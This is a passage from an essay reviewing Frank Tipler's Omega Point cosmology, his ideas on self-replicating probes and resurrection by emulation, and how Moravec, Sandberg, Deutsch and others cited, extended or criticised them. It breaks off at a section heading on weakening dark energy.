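# Frank Tipler's influence on transhumanism, mind emulation and Singularity thought

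## Tipler's three ideas and their sources, from the 1930s to 1994

Frank J. Tipler is an American mathematical physicist at Tulane University. He earned his doctorate in 1976 in global general relativity, which studies space and time as a whole, and later studied the far future of the universe. Outside physics he is known for three ideas: that self-copying machines will spread life through the universe, that computation can continue without limit before the universe collapses, and that computers in that last era will bring back the dead as emulations, simulations exact enough to reproduce everything that matters about a person.

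These ideas closely resemble some in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. They also resemble parts of the literature on the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast and deep to foresee. Tipler's "influence" on both can mean that a writer acknowledges borrowing an idea from him, or only that a writer cites him in passing, for a figure or as one name among several, and builds nothing on the citation. Similar views alone are not evidence of influence, because two people may have read the same earlier authors or started from the same premises. The same distinctions apply to Tipler's own debts, including the name of his theory.

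### The Omega Point, from Teilhard to Tipler

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who tried to join Catholicism with evolution. His order forbade him to publish his philosophical work, so his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, finished in 1940, came out only in 1955, the year he died. In his account, evolution has a direction, in which matter organises itself into more complex forms with more developed minds. Life covers the Earth as a biosphere, and thinking life then adds a second layer, the noosphere. As people crowd together and communicate, the noosphere tightens until all minds unite with one another and with Christ in what Teilhard called the Omega Point. To drive the process, he assumed a spiritual "radial" energy beside the ordinary kind that physicists measure. This energy allowed mind to escape the heat death, the state in which the universe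 has reached a uniform temperature and nothing more can happen.

In *The Physics of Immortality*, the fullest statement of his theory, Tipler (1994) calls the term "Omega Point" Teilhard's "only scientific contribution to this book" and rejects radial energy as simply wrong. But he lists four properties that his Omega Point shares with Teilhard's: it lets life escape the heat death, it lies on the boundary of time rather than at a moment within it, it is a single point, like the tip of a cone, and it can arise only in a closed and finite world. For Teilhard that world was the surface of the Earth, and for Tipler it is the whole universe. Tipler fully acknowledges that his physics has other sources. He took the problem from a 1979 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was the first to calculate what life would have to do to survive forever. Dyson was inspired by *The World, the Flesh and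 the Devil* (1929) by John Desmond Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist.

Teilhard's views on space make his link to Tipler look weaker still. He expected humanity to converge because the round Earth hems it in, and he doubted that people free to spread over an unlimited surface would ever have united. In a 1951 conversation that Tipler quotes, Teilhard dismissed hopes of colonising other planets and galaxies as a way to "dodge" the second coming. He considered material expansion into space a dead end, but Tipler's theory requires it. In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, Steinhart (2008) traces a line from Teilhard to Tipler, as other scholars do, and credits Teilhard with discussing the spread of human intelligence into the universe. But Steinhart aims to restate Teilhard charitably in modern terms, with computation in place of consciousness, and such a restatement can create a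 resemblance that was not in the original. The 1951 remark, though private, seems a better guide to Teilhard's view.

Tipler also says, in the abstract of *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), that he derived his key concepts "not from any religious tradition but from modern physical cosmology and computer science". He called himself an atheist at the time. His account should not be taken entirely at face value, because in the same paper he says that his connection with Teilhard is "more than a mere two words", answers questions that the Lutheran theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg had put to scientists, and proposes a "Teilhard boundary condition" for the quantum state of the universe. The 1994 book replaces this with an "Omega Point boundary condition". So Tipler acknowledged borrowing a name from Teilhard and pointed out some parallels, but he took no physics from him.

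### Machines that fill the galaxy

In a series of papers from 1980 on, Tipler argued that humanity is the only civilisation in the galaxy. He based his argument on self-replicating probes, which he called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann had outlined a machine that could build any device, including itself, from suitable material and instructions.

Tipler (2007) restates the case briefly in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*. A species with computers of human-level intelligence and ordinary rockets launches one probe. The probe mines asteroids at the nearest star and makes several copies of itself, which leave for other stars and do the same until every star in the galaxy has a probe. The species pays only for the first. Most stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so most intelligent species, if there were any, would have had billions of years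 to do this. No probes are here, so Tipler concludes that no such species exists in the galaxy. He thinks almost any motive would have been enough. A species that wanted to make contact would do better with one probe than with thousands of years of radio signals, and a species that only wanted to survive would have to leave home before its sun died. He also considers the objection that a cautious species would fear losing control of its machines, and answers that nobody can control their biological descendants either.

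Tipler says that present rockets would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star and 100 million years to fill the galaxy, but the second figure is too low. The nearest star is 4.3 light-years away and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so at that speed the crossing alone takes 100,000 ÷ 4.3 × 40,000 years, or roughly a billion, without counting time for making copies. Even the faster chemical rocket in the 1994 book, which reaches 90 kilometres per second by swinging past Jupiter and the Sun, would need more than 300 million years. His estimate of a "few million" years for a rocket travelling at a tenth of the speed of light is reasonable, since the crossing takes one million years and stops for copying could account for the rest. The error does little damage to his argument, because a billion years is still short compared with the head start he gives the older civilisations.

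The observation that nobody is here is the weaker part of the argument. By 1994 Tipler had shrunk the payload to 100 grams by assuming machinery that makes use of every atom, and a probe that small could easily go unnoticed in the asteroid belt. Astronomers would notice if the probes went on to build colonies and eventually take planets and stars apart for material, as Tipler expects. The inference therefore depends on the assumption that at least one lineage of probes would never stop expanding. Tipler supports this assumption with Darwinian reasoning about survival, which is suggestive but not proof.

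In the same book, Tipler proposes that humanity build the probes he had used in his argument about aliens. A 250-gigawatt laser pushes a sail to nine tenths of the speed of light, at a cost he guesses to be $260 billion. Each probe takes fifty years to start making copies, so colonisation advances about ten light-years every sixty years and covers the galaxy in about 600,000 years. Passengers travel as emulations, and Tipler calculates that a single payload could hold a city of 10,000 people. Life then spreads from galaxy to galaxy until it occupies the entire universe about 10^19 years from now. On Tipler's theory, this expansion is necessary because life that stays in one region cannot survive the end of the universe.

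### Computing without limit before the end

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), Tipler and the British astrophysicist John Barrow proposed the final anthropic principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it exists, never dies out. Tipler at first treated this as a postulate. In 1989 he recommended eternal life as a working hypothesis, arguing that a beautiful postulate is more likely to be correct than an ugly one. He admitted that no experiment had yet confirmed the theory he had built on it. By 2007 he was claiming that the survival of life follows from the known laws of physics.

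To work out what the postulate demands, Tipler first defines life as information that natural selection preserves, and a person as a program that can pass the Turing test by conversing like a human being. Life goes on forever if it meets three conditions. Some line of information processing must continue to the end of time. The number of bits processed along the way, within reach of communication, must be infinite. The amount of stored information must also grow without bound, since a computer with a fixed memory would eventually repeat the same thoughts. These conditions don't require infinite clock time, because they concern experiential time, which is measured in thoughts or computing steps. An infinite number of steps can fit into a finite number of years if they come faster and faster.

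Tipler's *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986) had already concluded that the universe must be closed and that its future boundary must be a single point. A closed universe has a finite volume but no edge, like the surface of a sphere but with one more dimension. In Tipler's models it expands to a maximum size and then recollapses to a final singularity of infinite density and temperature. He rules out universes that expand forever because their parts drift too far apart to communicate or to build ever larger memories. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the discovery in 1998 that cosmic expansion is speeding up refutes the assumption of recollapse.

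A collapsing universe looks like a bad place to compute. The irreversible storage of a bit costs a minimum amount of energy, and the minimum rises with temperature. (The 1989 paper has this relation upside down, a slip that the book corrects.) In standard notation the minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If P is the power available for computing, the number of bits N obeys

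N ≤ ∫ P / (kT ln 2) dt

with the integral running from now to the end of time. As the universe shrinks, T goes to infinity and each bit costs more and more. The total can still be infinite if power grows fast enough.

Suppose, for example, that temperature grows as 1/s and power as 1/s², where s is the time left before the end. Then P/T grows as 1/s, and the integral of 1/s between two moments depends only on the ratio of the times left. The stretch from one second to a tenth of a second before the end therefore allows as many operations as the stretch from a tenth to a hundredth, and the same is true of every further tenfold drop. There are infinitely many such drops before s reaches zero, so the total is infinite, although barely a second would pass on an outside clock. The condition is demanding, however. If power grew only as 1/s, like temperature, P/T would stay constant and the total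 would be finite.

In Tipler's theory, life gets its energy from the collapse of the universe. Gravitational energy is negative, and Tipler argues that it falls toward minus infinity as the universe shrinks, so the positive energy available to life can rise without limit while the total stays at zero. But energy can do work only if it flows from something hot to something cold. Dyson had assumed that a closed universe would contract equally in all directions and that the heat would kill everything in it. Tipler points out that contraction is normally uneven. Radiation heats up more along the directions that shrink faster, so one part of the sky becomes hotter than another. Life can use this difference as a source of energy, much as plants on Earth use the difference between the hot Sun and cold space.

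The other obstacle is event horizons, boundaries beyond which signals can never reach a given observer. Most collapsing universes develop them, which would divide the universal computer into pieces that cannot communicate. Tipler's solution adapts an idea that the physicist Charles Misner proposed for the beginning of time. If the universe shrinks by a factor of about 70 in one direction while keeping its size in the others, light can travel all the way around it once in that direction. The collapse must then switch to the second direction, then to the third, and repeat this cycle infinitely many times so that every place stays in contact with every other until the end. All histories then end at the same point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point.

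Left to itself, a universe would almost never collapse this way, so Tipler proposes that life steers it. The equations that govern the collapse are chaotic, and tiny pushes grow into enormous effects. A civilisation present everywhere could coordinate its pushes, which is why life would first have to fill the universe. Tipler's later paper *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography* cites a proof by MacCallum that, among possible starting conditions for a closed universe, those that end in a single point have measure zero, so a random choice would practically never hit one. Tipler took this as a reason to think that life must be there to steer the collapse, but a sceptic can equally take it as a reason to think that the Omega Point will not happen.

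Physicists have also questioned whether a shrinking universe can hold a growing memory. Ellis and Coule argued that under the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information fits into a region of given size and energy, the information the universe can store falls to zero as it shrinks to nothing. Tipler replies in *Genesis* that this form of the bound cannot apply to a closed universe without horizons, because it would violate the second law of thermodynamics at energies where physicists still trust that law. If he is right, the bound is no longer a barrier, but his reply does not describe a memory that works when no atom can exist. Laboratories could test some of the theory's other predictions. In the 1994 book, Tipler predicted a mass of 185 GeV for the top quark and 220 GeV for the Higgs boson, each give or take 20 GeV. The measured mass of the top quark is about 173 GeV, within his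 range, but that of the Higgs is about 125 GeV, far below the range he gave.

### Bringing back the dead

Tipler's argument for resurrection combines unlimited computing power with pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern of information, so that the same pattern in another material is the same person. He treats the human soul as a program that runs on the brain and stops at death. If a computer later runs the program again, the person is back, and for that person no time has passed.

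Tipler proposes two ways to recover the pattern of a person who died a million years before. The first uses the light that left the person. In a universe without horizons, all of it eventually reaches the computers near the end of the universe, which could in principle reconstruct the person's life from it. Tipler concedes that he cannot say how much information would survive the scattering and noise. The second way needs no record of the person. The number of possible human beings is finite, so a large enough computer can emulate all of them, including everyone who ever lived.

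The finite number comes from the Bekenstein bound. As Tipler applies it, the number of bits inside a sphere cannot exceed about 3 × 10^43 times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A human being weighs less than 100 kilograms and fits into a sphere one metre in radius, which gives at most about 3 × 10^45 bits and therefore about 10^(10^45) possible states. The same method gives some 10^(10^123) possible states for the entire visible universe, so the computers could emulate everyone's surroundings too. In 1989 Tipler had used a cruder count, with 10^(10^6) possible human genomes and 2^(10^15) possible sets of memories for each. All these numbers are finite, and near the Omega Point computing capacity passes any finite number. Tipler expects the resurrection in the last tiny fraction of a second of clock time, when the emulation will take up a trivial share of that capacity. He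 thinks the minds of that era will resurrect people because they seek total knowledge and because this kindness will require almost none of their resources.

Brute force produces everyone who could have existed, including people who never did and countless versions of each real person with false memories. Without a record, nobody could tell which ones had lived. This doesn't trouble Tipler, because he accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible history is real and each of these people therefore lived somewhere.

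Uploading, the proposal more familiar among transhumanists, also depends on pattern identity, but it moves the mind of a living or preserved person to a computer by scanning the brain. It therefore cannot help people whose brains have decayed. Tipler's method does not need a brain or any record, but it requires a computer that could not exist until the universe was about to end. In 1989 he used the word "upload" in a different sense, to mean the transfer of people who are already simulations into the universal mind around them.

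The classic objection to both is that a copy is not the original. The philosopher Antony Flew raised it against resurrection in general. He argued that even a perfect replica of a dead man would be somebody else, and that punishing it for the man's sins would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other did. Tipler first replied that twins have different memories, while two beings with the same genes and the same mental program do not differ at all, and that courts already treat a copied computer program as the same program.

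In the book, Tipler shifted the argument to physics. Two systems in the same quantum state are indistinguishable even in principle, and this has visible effects. Mixing a cubic metre each of two different gases at ordinary pressure can supply enough energy to light a 40-watt bulb for an hour, while mixing two volumes of the same gas supplies none. Tipler argues that if there is no physical difference between an original and its replica, philosophers should not invent one. He adds that the body replaces much of its matter during life, so an ordinary person also persists as a pattern.

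This is a serious reply, but it proves less than he wants. Physicists who treat two oxygen molecules as interchangeable still count two of them, and Flew was worried about whether there is one person here or two. Tipler also weakens his own case when he says that an exact quantum copy is unnecessary and that reproducing the essential personality would be enough, a view he shares with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had proposed resurrection by simulation before him. The bulb experiment supports his argument only for exact copies. For anything looser he has to rely on the continuity of the pattern, which is a philosophical position and not a result in physics. At a colloquium at Tulane in 1990, Flew conceded that if such emulations really were going to exist, it would be reasonable to stretch the word "person" to cover them, though he did not believe that the technology would ever come.

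In *Universe creation on a computer*, McCabe (2018) disputes an earlier step in Tipler's argument, the claim that simulated people exist because they can do everything real people do to establish that they exist, such as thinking and acting on their surroundings. McCabe argues that a digital simulation has no objective relation to the thing it simulates. It is only a physical process in a computer that somebody interprets as a person or a world, so nobody can live inside it. If this is correct, the question of whether the copy is the original does not arise, because no simulated person exists, and uploading to a digital computer would fail for the same reason.

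## Moravec and the first transhumanists, 1988 to 1999

In *Mind Children* (October 1988), the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would match human intelligence within about fifty years and then overtake it. He proposed that people keep up by becoming programs themselves, and he suggested that superintelligent machines could bring back the dead. Tipler published his own theory of resurrection in 1989, shortly after Moravec.

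### Scanning the living, rebuilding the dead

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) describes a surgical procedure for transferring a living person's mind to a computer. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and lays a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the top few millimetres and record the signals between neurons, and the surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that imitates the tissue. The patient can press a button to temporarily replace the tissue with the program, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

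The patient never loses consciousness, which makes it easier to believe that the same person comes out at the end. But Moravec also allows quicker methods and says the finished program could run on two or more machines as two or more versions of the patient. He evidently did not think continuity was essential.

The New Atlantis, an American journal often critical of transhumanism, quotes a proposal in *Mind Children* for machines to recreate the dead, whose brains can no longer be scanned. If a partial record of the person exists, the machines fill the gaps from the genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of friends. If there is no record, they work as archaeologists do, but with far better instruments, perhaps measuring buried objects atom by atom. Moravec thought they could rebuild long-dead people "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life". He also imagined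 a simulator big enough to model the whole surface of the Earth and run its history backward and forward to try out different plausible pasts. *Re: Reanimating life* (2002), a message to a transhumanist mailing list, relays an email in which Moravec expected AIs with an intelligence "somewhere between Sherlock Holmes and God" to do this work.

The New Atlantis objects that the surviving evidence about someone like Isaac Newton has enormous gaps, nearly all concerns his outward life, and can be read by historians in many ways. A cinema ticket may show that somebody saw a film, but not what they thought of it. Moravec's own figures support the objection. He puts the human genome at about a billion bits, and *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) estimates that a brain would fit into fewer than 10^15. If a brain needs anything near that many, even a complete genome supplies only about a millionth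 of what a copy requires. The rest would have to come from traces that may no longer exist, and no amount of intelligence can recover information that is permanently lost.

Much of the evidence about the past has left Earth as light. Archaeologists on Earth could never catch up with the light that reflected off Newton, but in Tipler's collapsing universe it eventually comes back. His first method of resurrection is therefore close to Moravec's, except that his cosmology returns some of the lost evidence. Emulating all possible people is different because it needs no evidence about any particular person. Tipler says it would be enough to know that human beings were coded in DNA.

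Tipler also has a reason to want this method even if good records survive. Under quantum mechanics, no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown state, but a machine can be built to produce one particular state. If being the same person requires being in exactly the same quantum state, the only sure way to bring someone back is to build a machine for every state a human being could be in and run them all. Moravec does not need to go so far because he wants to preserve only the essential personality.

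The two methods require vastly different amounts of computing. Moravec allows 10^18 bits for a person with a body and immediate surroundings. The roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived would therefore take up 10^29 bits, a negligible share of the 10^54 or so bits that the solar system could store at a hundred atoms per bit. Tipler's count of possible sets of memories, 2^(10^15), has about 300 trillion digits. No quantity of ordinary matter could hold that many sets, so his method needs the unlimited capacity he expects near the Omega Point. The dates differ for the same reason. According to Tipler, Moravec expected the resurrection before our machine descendants had filled the Milky Way, while exact emulation of everyone has to wait until the last instant of the universe.

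### Who cited whom

In 1994 Tipler openly borrowed from Moravec, mostly numbers. His interstellar probes needed computers of human-level intelligence, so he had to estimate how much computing power that required. Moravec had compared the retina with programs that do the same work, such as detecting edges and motion, and concluded that the retina performs the equivalent of a billion computer instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Tipler adopted this as the best available estimate of the brain's speed. He combined it with Moravec's finding that computers had become a thousand times more powerful every twenty years, and predicted personal computers with human-level processing power by 2030.

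Tipler says that he, Moravec and the philosopher Robert Nozick independently discovered the mechanism for resurrection at about the same time, and he takes the coincidence as a sign that it was "an idea whose time has come". This is his own testimony, and Moravec's book was already out when Tipler's paper appeared. But the claim is believable because Tipler and Moravec reached the idea by different routes. Moravec started from archaeology and robotics, and Tipler from the unlimited computing of the Omega Point and a physical limit on how many different people are possible. Both also use the phrase "pattern identity", which Tipler attributes to philosophers, naming John Locke among the defenders of the view.

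Moravec's citations of Tipler come late. Moravec ended his 1989 article with a civilisation that spreads outward from the Sun, merges with any others it meets and might turn the entire universe into one thinking entity. This sounds very much like Tipler, but the article never mentions him. *Pigs in Cyberspace* doesn't mention him either, although it uses the Bekenstein bound, as Tipler did, and applies it to a hydrogen atom. Both texts resemble Tipler's work, and the second shares a source with it in Bekenstein, but neither shows that Moravec drew on Tipler.

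The acknowledgement is in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec 1998), apparently written as a chapter of his 1999 book *Robot*. Moravec starts from the observation that whether a process counts as a simulation depends on how it is interpreted. With a large enough table to translate its states, any process, even the jostling of atoms in a rock, can count as a simulation of any world. He concludes that every interpretation is a reality of its own and that the physical world is just the abstract world that happens to contain us. McCabe later began from much the same point and drew the opposite conclusion, that nobody lives inside a simulation.

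If all possible worlds are equally real, Moravec has to explain what distinguishes ours from the rest. He proposes that observers inside it perceive it and make sense of it. Human beings seem far too few and not nearly intelligent enough to do that for a whole universe, so he turns to Barrow and Tipler, citing both *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* and Tipler's 1994 book. He describes their closed universe, the mind that fills it and the infinite thinking that mind does before the universe ends, and calls their cosmology consistent with his own. On his reading, the final mind's endless contemplation of its past makes our universe real.

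Tipler's theory thus contributed to Moravec's later metaphysics, but Moravec had already proposed uploading and resurrection ten years earlier. In his 1998 account of death, which does not depend on the Omega Point, he argues that a dying person's consciousness always continues in some possible world, perhaps in the mind of a superintelligent successor or somewhere more like a dream.

The same text contains an argument against Tipler, although Moravec does not use it that way. He imagines a library of all possible books. As a whole it contains no information, because finding a particular book means choosing it letter by letter, which is as much work as writing it. A computer that has emulated all possible people has the same problem. Newton is among them, but picking him out would take all the information about him that the method was supposed to do without.

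Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological Singularity, also cited Barrow and Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* in his 1993 essay on the subject. He used it, together with Dyson's work, to support an aside about the best outcome he could imagine, in which people would be immortal, or at least live as long as the universe can be made to last. His main argument, that machines more intelligent than humans will soon make the future unpredictable, does not depend on the citation.

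### Why the Omega Point would be kind

Moravec did not promise that the dead would enjoy their return. In 1995 he told *Wired*, in an interview excerpted in Elon University's archive of predictions, that robots were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us. But in *Pigs in Cyberspace* the superminds of the future think of human beings about as often as we think of particular bacteria. They are so powerful that even these rare thoughts replay all of human history many times, sometimes accurately and sometimes with artistic changes. Moravec thinks the present moment is almost certainly one of these replays. The people in them are as alive as anyone, and what happens to them depends on why the supermind recreated them.

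Tipler wanted to show that the emulated dead would be safe. He treats the decision to emulate them separately from the decision to let them live forever, and attributes the first to curiosity. Life near the end of the universe will need total knowledge to survive, he argues, so it will work through every past that could have led to its own time, much as biologists today try to recreate the simplest organisms of the early Earth.

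Eternal life would take more resources, because a human memory would be full after about a thousand years. Somebody would then have to enlarge it, merge the person into a greater mind or guide the person to some kind of perfection. Tipler doesn't say which. He admits that the dead could neither offer anything in return nor force anyone to do it.

Tipler's basic argument is that computing capacity will grow without limit, so if the minds of the future wait long enough, they will need only a tiny fraction of it to look after everyone who ever lived. Doing good will then take hardly more computing capacity than doing evil, and he thinks we can reasonably expect them to do good.

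He supports this with game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each gain by cheating the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, and later Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, studied what happens when players meet repeatedly. If players care enough about the future and are almost certain to meet again, they benefit from cooperating at first and turning hostile only toward those who have just been hostile. According to Tipler, Axelrod also found that the easiest way to follow this strategy is to be generous to everybody whenever that takes little sacrifice. Near the Omega Point there are no horizons, so every mind can expect to deal with every other infinitely often, and Tipler concludes that all of them will be altruistic in this way.

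Tipler then cites the economist Gary Becker, who defined an altruist as someone whose satisfaction rises when another person's does. He takes this as a definition of selfless love, the *agape* of the New Testament, and concludes that we will probably live forever because the Omega Point loves us.

The argument is weakest when applied to the dead. Cooperation benefits a player in repeated games because the other player can return a favour or punish a betrayal, and the dead can do neither. The game theory may explain why the last minds would be decent to each other, but it covers the emulated dead only if those minds make a general habit of generosity and extend it to beings with no power. Tipler concedes that his case is not rigorous, but he claims complete rigour for the converse, that if we do receive immortality, love will be the reason. This does not follow either, because the curiosity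 that led the minds to emulate us might also lead them to keep us running.

### The extropians and Sandberg's commentary

The extropians were the best-known transhumanist circle of the 1990s. They gathered around the magazine *Extropy*, which the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988, and around an email list. They followed Moravec closely. Easton's *FYI:psychoceramics* (1997), forwarded to the list that April, reviews a Moravec manuscript that had not yet been published. Tipler's theory had its own mailing list, and transhumanists argued about the theory on their web pages. The most thorough of these discussions is by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later became a researcher at Oxford.

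Sandberg admired the ambition of Tipler's theory. He observed that most physicists speculate boldly about the distant past but not about the distant future, and he counted Dyson and Tipler among the founders of "physical eschatology", the study of how the universe might develop and what life could do about it. He more or less agreed with Tipler about emulation and personal identity, and he found it interesting in itself that the laws of physics did not seem to rule out endless life in a collapsing universe. He hoped someone might one day turn the Omega Point into an engineering project, which he called the transhumanist perspective. But he did not think the theory was sound as it stood, and he did not credit Tipler with the idea of scientific resurrection, because Moravec had already suggested it.

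Sandberg's main complaint was that proofs were missing. Tipler had promised to prove that life will last forever, but Sandberg found no proof. He thought the theory itself might be meant to serve as one, which would be circular. Tipler also hadn't shown that anything could compute in the heat near the end of the universe. Sandberg thought it might be possible, because people have shown how to build computers out of model trains, ropes and billiard balls, and plasma might work too, but he wanted at least a demonstration that such a design exists.

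Sandberg was just as doubtful that life could steer the collapse. Tipler appealed to chaos but never described how anyone would push a universe, and life on opposite sides could not coordinate its pushes until the steering had already succeeded. The work might also take too long. In their 1986 book, Barrow and Tipler estimated that taking a galaxy apart would take 10^22 years, far longer than Tipler later allowed for life to occupy the whole universe. Sandberg credited John Walker with a further objection, that every black hole has an event horizon, so all of them would have to disappear before the end. Black holes do evaporate, but one with the mass of the Sun would take about 10^67 years, far longer than Tipler's universe lasts.

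Sandberg noticed that Tipler dismissed some of these threats by assuming that the Omega Point would happen. Tipler argued, for example, that quantum fluctuations could not wipe out life near the end of the universe, because then there would be no Omega Point. A physicist may assume a condition about the end of the universe and work out what follows, but must justify the assumption through its predictions, and Tipler's prediction for the Higgs boson failed.

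On benevolence, Sandberg pointed to other simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which altruists spread through a selfish population because they help each other. Once nearly everyone is an altruist, cheats find plenty of victims and take over, and the cycle starts again. An infinite future could therefore contain an infinite series of "wars in Heaven". Sandberg also saw no reason to expect a single mind. Mitchell Porter, another participant in these debates, argued that infinite time leaves room for foresight as well as error and malice. Sandberg replied that the universe might just as well end up divided among a billion separate gods that never merge.

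He gave more weight to the argument that resurrection would take almost none of the available resources. If so, one altruist among many beings with different goals would be enough to bring everyone back. But sadists could just as easily resurrect everyone into an eternal hell. This seems the most damaging of his objections, because it accepts Tipler's physics and economics. Unlimited resources would make every wish easy to fulfil, so they are not evidence of which wishes the last minds will have.

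As a transhumanist, Sandberg had one more reservation. Mainstream immortalists were working to stop people from dying in the near future. Tipler hardly acknowledged them, and Sandberg worried that people who expected the Omega Point to provide eternal life would feel little need to pursue it themselves.

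## The accelerating universe and Kurzweil's finite version, 1997 to 2005

Tipler's most prominent scientific defender was David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch accepted the physics of the Omega Point but rejected the theology. Unlimited computation mattered to him because of what he called the Turing principle, which holds that the laws of physics allow a machine that can simulate every physically possible environment. Such a machine would need unlimited memory and steps, and Tipler's collapsing universe would provide both. Deutsch thought that Tipler's exaggerated claims had led other scientists and philosophers to reject the theory. The cosmologist George Ellis, for one, had called the 1994 book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a *Nature* review.

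Deutsch had changed his mind by *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he called the theory "refuted" and "ruled out by observation".

### What astronomers found in 1998

The observation came from two teams that measured type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all reach nearly the same peak brightness. Astronomers can therefore tell how far away they are from how bright they look. The distant ones were fainter, and so farther away, than they would have been if gravity had been slowing the expansion of the universe, which meant that the expansion was speeding up.

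Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy. In the simplest version, dark energy is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space grows. Matter thins out as the universe expands, so dark energy eventually dominates and the expansion accelerates forever. According to the satellite data that Tipler cites, dark energy already makes up 73% of the content of the universe, with 23% dark matter and 4% ordinary matter.

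A closed universe containing only matter would have to recollapse. With enough dark energy, even a closed universe can expand forever, and Tipler's theory then fails in two ways. There is no collapse to supply unlimited energy, and there is an event horizon, because distant galaxies recede too fast for anyone to reach them. Tipler puts this horizon at about 10 billion light-years from us.

Tipler doesn't dispute any of this. He and Barrow had argued in 1986 that intelligent life would die out in a universe that accelerates forever, and he says his theory would be false if ours did. He adds that his 1994 book predicted an acceleration during the contracting phase, and that he should have realised it could also happen during expansion.

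### Tipler's reply

In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the final anthropic principle "pure speculation". He thought that calling it a principle gave it no special standing in science, although he found the Omega Point hypothesis interesting as philosophy. Tipler then claimed that the known laws of physics require life to survive.

In a 2007 paper, Tipler argues that the universe must stop expanding and collapse before its black holes evaporate completely. Black holes evaporate slowly, and Stephen Hawking had argued that one that evaporated completely would destroy the information inside it. This would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time. If the universe expanded forever, all black holes would have time to evaporate.

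He then rules out event horizons with the argument from his reply to Ellis and Coule, that horizons would bring the Bekenstein bound into conflict with the second law of thermodynamics. If horizons existed, the information in the universe would fall to zero, and so would its entropy, a measure of disorder that the second law never allows to decrease. A collapse without horizons is so improbable that the second law also forbids the universe to drift into one, so life must be there to steer it.

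Physicists have questioned the first steps of Tipler's argument. At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists, including himself, do not accept Hawking's proof. Tipler answered that most of them had still not explained how information gets out of a black hole, and that every other solution requires new laws of physics. But Hawking himself had already given up the conclusion in July 2004, when he accepted that the information is not lost and conceded a bet on the question to the physicist John Preskill.

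The step about entropy has a similar problem. The physicist Raphael Bousso reformulated the Bekenstein bound so that it no longer forces information to zero near a singularity with horizons. Tipler (2008) acknowledges in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model as a Theory* that Bekenstein has accepted this version. Tipler thinks Bekenstein was right the first time. Tipler may be right, but an argument that depends on the older version does not follow from physics that everyone accepts.

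Even if the argument were sound, something would have to stop the acceleration. Tipler's proposal starts from the Higgs field, which fills all space and gives particles their mass. In the Standard Model, its energy acts like an enormous negative cosmological constant, equivalent to about 10^26 grams per cubic centimetre. A positive contribution must cancel almost all of it, because the observed density of dark energy is only about 10^-29 grams per cubic centimetre, 10^55 times less. Tipler suggests that the cancellation would be perfect if the Higgs field were in its lowest energy state. He thinks the field is slightly above that state because the universe contains more matter than antimatter, and that the uncancelled remainder is dark energy.

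If so, life could end the acceleration by destroying matter. Reversing the process that created matter in the early universe would release all of its mass as energy, whereas fusing hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases only 0.7%. Tipler predicts that our descendants will discover how to reverse the process and make it their main source of energy. As they use up their matter, the Higgs field will settle, the acceleration will stop and the universe will recollapse.

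Matter has to disappear everywhere, including in regions beyond the horizon that our descendants can never reach. Tipler therefore concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region the size of the visible universe, and that they will destroy the matter there.

This is hard to reconcile with Tipler's argument elsewhere in the same paper that intelligent life is extremely rare. He cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that intelligence has less than a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of evolving on a planet with single-celled life. Tipler tries to resolve this by denying that evolution is really random. Under unitarity, the final state of the universe determines the past as much as the past determines the future, and he argues that a final state with life in it requires intelligence to evolve where it is needed. But unitarity only links the states at different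 times, so to show that the final state contains life, Tipler has to rely on the disputed argument about black holes and entropy.

Timing is also a problem, because species on either side of a horizon cannot exchange signals and so could not know whether the others were doing their share. Tipler expects each species to burn its matter to stay alive, which would make coordination unnecessary, but that is a strong assumption to make about every species in the universe.

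Some of the theory can be tested much sooner. Tipler argues that the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe is not ordinary electromagnetic radiation but a related field that interacts more weakly with matter. If he is right, 39% more of it should get through a graphite filter 290 ångströms thick, about a thousandth of the width of a fine hair. A positive result would support his account of the early universe, but it would not show that anyone will ever stop the expansion. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, reviewing Tipler's book *The Physics of Christianity* in *New Scientist* in 2007, called it an extreme case of "uncritical and unsubstantiated arguments" by an intelligent professional scientist.

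### If dark energy is weakening

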